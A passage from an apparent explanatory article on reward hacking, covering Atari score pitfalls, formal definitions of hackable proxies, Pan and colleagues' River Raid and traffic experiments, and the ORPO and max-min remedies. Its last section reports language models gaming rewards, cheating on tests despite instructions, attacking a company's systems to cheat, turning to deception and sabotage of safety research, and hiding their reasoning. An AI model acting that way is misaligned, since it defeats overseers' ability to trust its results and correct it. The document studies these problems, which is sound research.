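The experimenter doesn't choose the native score, which is the practical advantage Bellemare and colleagues wanted from Atari games. The score therefore offers an independent check on a reward written by a researcher. The skier that stopped between the flags was doing well on its hand-written reward, but its game score would have exposed the problem at once. The score is also easy to obtain, because the emulator supplies it on every frame. The repairs for Kangaroo, Skiing and Pong, by contrast, needed a program that finds each object and researchers who knew the games well enough to specify which way to climb.

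Because the scoring rules stay fixed, researchers can also recheck old claims against new standards. Toromanoff and colleagues compared their agents with human world records, which exist for 58 of the 61 games. On the usual scale, where random play is 0% and a standard human tester is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%. Rainbow-IQN's median was only 3.1% of the way from random play to the record, although earlier papers had described weaker agents as superhuman. A reward that one research group wrote for one experiment has no such archive of results.

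Scores are comparable only when researchers follow the same rules. In its original results, Rainbow scored a median of 4.2% of the world records. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it with sticky actions, all 18 joystick moves and no signal for lost lives, the median fell to 2.6%. That drop is nearly as large as the gap they found between Rainbow and the older DQN under the same conditions.

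Scores also depend on the time limit. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore proposed a standard test called SABER, which in practice lets a game run for up to 100 hours and stops it early only after 5 minutes without a reward. An agent that loops around a small bonus can keep playing under this rule, but its score will be low compared with a good human player's.

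The score counter can also fail. In Asterix, it returns to zero at one million points, and the emulator reports this as a loss of a million. One agent played almost perfectly but finished with seemingly random scores between zero and a million, so a weaker agent could have ranked above it. The recommended fix is to ignore any reward below −1,000, since none of the 61 games takes away that many points in normal play.

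## What happens when a proxy is optimised harder

The skier that stopped between two flags was doing well on a *proxy reward*, a training reward that stands in for what the designer wants. An agent that is more capable or trains for longer usually earns more proxy reward, but it may achieve less of the intended goal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine proxies, each against a "true reward" that measured the intended goal, and found that the true reward fell for five of them. Neither of their two proxies for the Atari game River Raid was among the five, although one did harm when the agent trained for too long.

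### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when a proxy is open to this problem. Let P(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the proxy, and T(π) its expected return under the true reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π)

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an agent that improves on it can never do worse on the true reward.

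One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two clean. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

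That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing. This is worth 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 to the owner, so the two rewards now rank these options in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. If neither condition holds, some small shift in these visits raises one return and lowers the other, and an agent that can freely adjust its action probabilities can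 make that shift.

Potential-based shaping falls under the first exception because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. The second exception covers rewards from which the agent learns nothing, such as 000 in the Pong experiment by Muszyński and colleagues. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy doesn't help, because small shifts are still possible within that set.

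Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line. The visit counts of two policies always do, so a proxy that ranks one policy above the other must either match the true reward's order or reverse it.

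### Two Pong agents that rank oppositely

Two of Muszyński and colleagues' agents show such a reversal. After nine million steps, the agent rewarded while the ball was between the paddles retained the ball better (229 steps per point against 112), and the agent rewarded while the ball was behind the opponent scored more (505 points against 98). If these test averages reflect the agents' expected returns, each goal is a hackable proxy for the other on any set of policies that includes both agents' policies. Chance variation between tests is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

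Comparing the two agents doesn't show that training an agent to score would shorten its rallies, because they were trained separately. Both agents also did better than random play at scoring and at keeping the ball in play. A beginner that learns to return the ball improves at both, and the goals conflict only later. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking, since the agent may never come across the policies on which the rewards conflict.

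### River Raid

To find out when agents do come across such policies, Pan and colleagues trained agents on proxies and measured the true reward separately. For River Raid, they used IMPALA as the learning algorithm and built two pairs of rewards:

| | Smooth flying | "Pacifist run" |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Staying alive as long as possible while moving smoothly | The game score |
| Proxy | The same, but with too small a penalty for unsteady movement | Staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible |
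| Effect of larger networks | No drop in the true reward | Agents flew better, survived much longer and scored more |
| Effect of longer training | Both rewards rose at first, then the true reward fell as the proxy rose | Not reported |

The paper's overview describes the goal slightly differently, as scoring points with smooth movement, and lists both proxies as harmless. That listing evidently refers to the tests with larger networks, because longer training on the smooth-flying proxy lowered the true reward. Presumably the agent first learned to stay alive, which both rewards encourage, and then survived longer by moving less smoothly.

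Players usually score by shooting, so the larger agents trained on the pacifist proxy lost points by shooting less. But they flew far enough to gain more points from passing checkpoints than they lost. Toromanoff and colleagues' account of the game suggests that shooting less may also help by leaving the fuel containers intact.

Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running. They earned a high proxy reward by surviving without shooting. A designer who looks only for a proxy reward that rises as the true reward falls might miss this exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats that divergence as a working sign of over-optimisation, but notes that an exploit can also be present from the beginning or leave the quality of the work unchanged.

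### Sudden changes elsewhere

The other three environments simulated road traffic, a COVID epidemic and insulin treatment for diabetes. Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the size of the networks, with parameter counts ranging over two to four orders of magnitude. They also gave traffic agents finer control over acceleration and COVID agents better information through more testing. In both cases the true reward tended to fall while the proxy changed little.

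In four of the nine cases, three in traffic and one in the epidemic, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops *phase transitions*. River Raid had none. In one traffic task, the agent controls cars joining a motorway, and the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars with little disruption, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the stopped cars never arrived.

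Reward hacking occurred even when the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated. The correlation was positive in most cases of hacking, though usually weaker for trained agents than for agents early in training. Checking a proxy on agents early in training can therefore make a designer overconfident in it.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect problematic policies without access to the true reward. Their detectors compared how often a policy and a trusted policy would choose each action in the same situations. The table gives the chance that a detector rated a randomly chosen problematic policy as more unusual than a randomly chosen acceptable one, for which guessing would give 50%.

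| Task | Problematic policies | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

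Both columns use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With another common measure, the average distance scored 45.2% on the epidemic task, which is worse than guessing. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The samples were also small. In the first row, 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies form only 21 pairs, so 81.0% means 17 correct pairs.

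Pan and colleagues didn't test the detectors on River Raid, which might have triggered false alarms. The larger pacifist agents presumably flew quite differently from the smaller ones but scored higher on the true reward, and measuring only the distance from a trusted policy can't distinguish an improvement from an exploit.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The same kind of distance can serve as a penalty during training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly than Skalse and colleagues do. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that a trusted policy produces. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. If the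 trusted policy were random play, for instance, neither of the two Pong agents would count as hacking, since both beat random play on both goals.

The remedy, called ORPO, trains the agent to maximise

average proxy reward − λ√χ²

Here χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the trusted policy's. For each action in each state, it squares the difference between the two policies' shares of time and divides by the trusted policy's share, then adds up the results. Suppose a trusted Pong agent spends 5% of its time holding the ball before a serve and a new agent spends 50%. If we count only holding and playing, χ² is 0.45²/0.05 + 0.45²/0.95, or 4.26. If the trusted agent had held the ball 50% of the time and the new one 95%, χ² would be only 0.81. The penalty is therefore heaviest for behaviour that the trusted policy rarely shows.

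The penalty's weight λ equals σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy and r is the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward. The penalty disappears when the correlation is perfect.

The drawback is that the agent can't go far beyond what the trusted policy already does. If the trusted policy never takes some action, the formula divides by zero and the penalty for taking that action is infinite. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent penalised for departing from a policy that never leaves the first room could not leave it either, so this remedy counteracts a curiosity reward. The designer also needs an acceptable policy to begin with.

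### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further by training the agent against every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r. The agent looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of these rewards:

maximise over policies π: the minimum, over all rewards R with correlation r, of the average of R under π

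They show that the minimum has an exact formula. If we scale all rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy, and call the new policy's average proxy reward p, then

worst case = r·p − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − p²)

The table shows the result for some example values:

| Policy | p | χ² | Worst case, r = 0.9 | Worst case, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
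| Moderate change | 2 | 5 | 1.36 | −0.12 |
| Large change | 2 | 20 | 0.06 | −2.87 |

A positive number means the change is guaranteed to improve on the trusted policy, provided that the true reward is among those considered. At r = 0.9, the moderate change is clearly worthwhile, but the guaranteed gain from the large change is almost zero. At r = 0.4, neither change is safe.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, none of them an Atari game. They used Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations but not River Raid. The other two were a small grid in which an agent waters tomatoes, and a language model trained on a reward learned from human preferences. In the table, the first three columns of results give the true reward in each environment's own units. The last two give the worst case on the scaled version, excluding behaviour that a detector network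 or sampling identified as absent from the trusted policy.

| Environment | Trusted policy | ORPO | Max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63.3 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

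The max-min agents beat the trusted policy on the true reward in all five environments, while ORPO fell below it in the epidemic. But the max-min agents earned less true reward than ORPO in traffic, tomatoes and the language model, because they were trained for the worst case. This comparison somewhat favours ORPO, since its settings came from a search that used the true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally have.

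The worst cases are much better than ORPO's in most environments, as expected from a method trained on that measure. But they are all negative, while the trusted policy scores exactly 0 by the formula. A designer who cared only about the worst case would therefore do better to keep the trusted policy unchanged.

The guarantee is more useful if the designer knows which features the true reward depends on. In a second version, Liu and colleagues considered only weighted sums of known features, which raised the worst case to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the epidemic. When they allowed for features of the true reward that the proxy had left out, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

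Both versions also depend on a correlation, r, that the designer has to guess. In the tomato task, the main version earned between 6.65 and 8.24 for r between 0.2 and 0.6, compared with 5.96 for the trusted policy. Outside that range it earned about 1 or less. In the traffic task, r = 0.3 gave −750 but r = 0.7 gave −1,399, much worse than the trusted policy.

### How far this carries over to language models

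Language models trained by reinforcement learning fail in some of the same ways as Atari agents. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted nine small grid tasks from 2017 into text. In one task, Boat Race, the agent gets an observed reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden reward measures progress around the track. An agent can collect the observed reward by stepping on and off a single tile, much as agents in Bank Heist kept collecting the same bonus.

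Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models on the observed reward. In Boat Race, training raised the observed reward of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models to about 22, but their hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. The models had started near the bottom on both measures, so the gap came from training. More detailed credit for individual steps didn't solve the problem, nor did a longer history or a mild bonus for varied output in the tasks where the researchers tried them. In another task, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit.

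In that other task, a short route crosses a tile that reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. The hidden reward stayed near 0 in the two smallest models. At 7 billion parameters, it rose to about 10 in two of three runs, as the observed reward rose to about 25. At 14 billion, the hidden reward rose to about 25 and the observed reward to about 40. The larger models took improper shortcuts but still earned more hidden reward than the smaller ones. As with the larger River Raid agents, more capability helped despite a flawed proxy, although the largest model's training stopped before it had settled.

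In a third task, the agent loses 1 point per step while looking for a goal on an island, a penalty similar to the constant rewards that Burda and colleagues discuss. Smaller models learned to walk into the water because they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering around.

The causes differ, however. An Atari agent gets stuck when its early, largely random moves never reach anything better. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the language models' failures to competence, because the models can read the grid from the start and so head for the nearest reward without ever trying the alternatives.

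Prior knowledge can also help. Without training on the task or a description of the goal, the reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps in Boat Race and earned a hidden reward of 48. GPT-5-mini fell into the loop and earned 13. Its observed reward was also lower, at 9 compared with Qwen's 24, so the loop was poor play rather than a successful exploit of the proxy. Telling a non-reasoning Qwen3 model to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22. An Atari agent that learns only from points has no comparable way to infer or be told what the designer wants.

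A language model may know what the designer wants and still do something else. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, cites a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR. With the original prompt, a model hacked the task in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when METR told it not to cheat, 95% when METR asked it to use only the methods the designer likely intended, and 70% when METR explicitly asked it not to reward hack. All of these rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests small samples, so the differences between prompts may mean little. The high rate under every prompt is harder to attribute to chance.

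Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable language models hack more often. Two studies found that they generally do, each with one company's models as an exception, and another found the opposite. This fits Pan and colleagues' results, where the answer depended on the proxy. Rogero is more confident that exploits become more sophisticated with capability. Some River Raid agents found a bug in their simulator, but they could act only through joystick inputs. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

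Learning to exploit a proxy can also change a model's behaviour in other areas. Rogero reports that when Anthropic's models learned to reward hack, they also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. This can't happen to an Atari agent that learns to fight monkeys instead of rescuing a joey, because it has no behaviour outside the game.

Language models allow remedies that have no equivalent in Atari. In "inoculation prompting", developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to hack against instructions. Anthropic found that this reduced the spread from hacking to other bad behaviour, though Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which sometimes includes an explicit plan to cheat. But if they penalise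 such plans during training, the model may learn to hide its reasoning and continue hacking.
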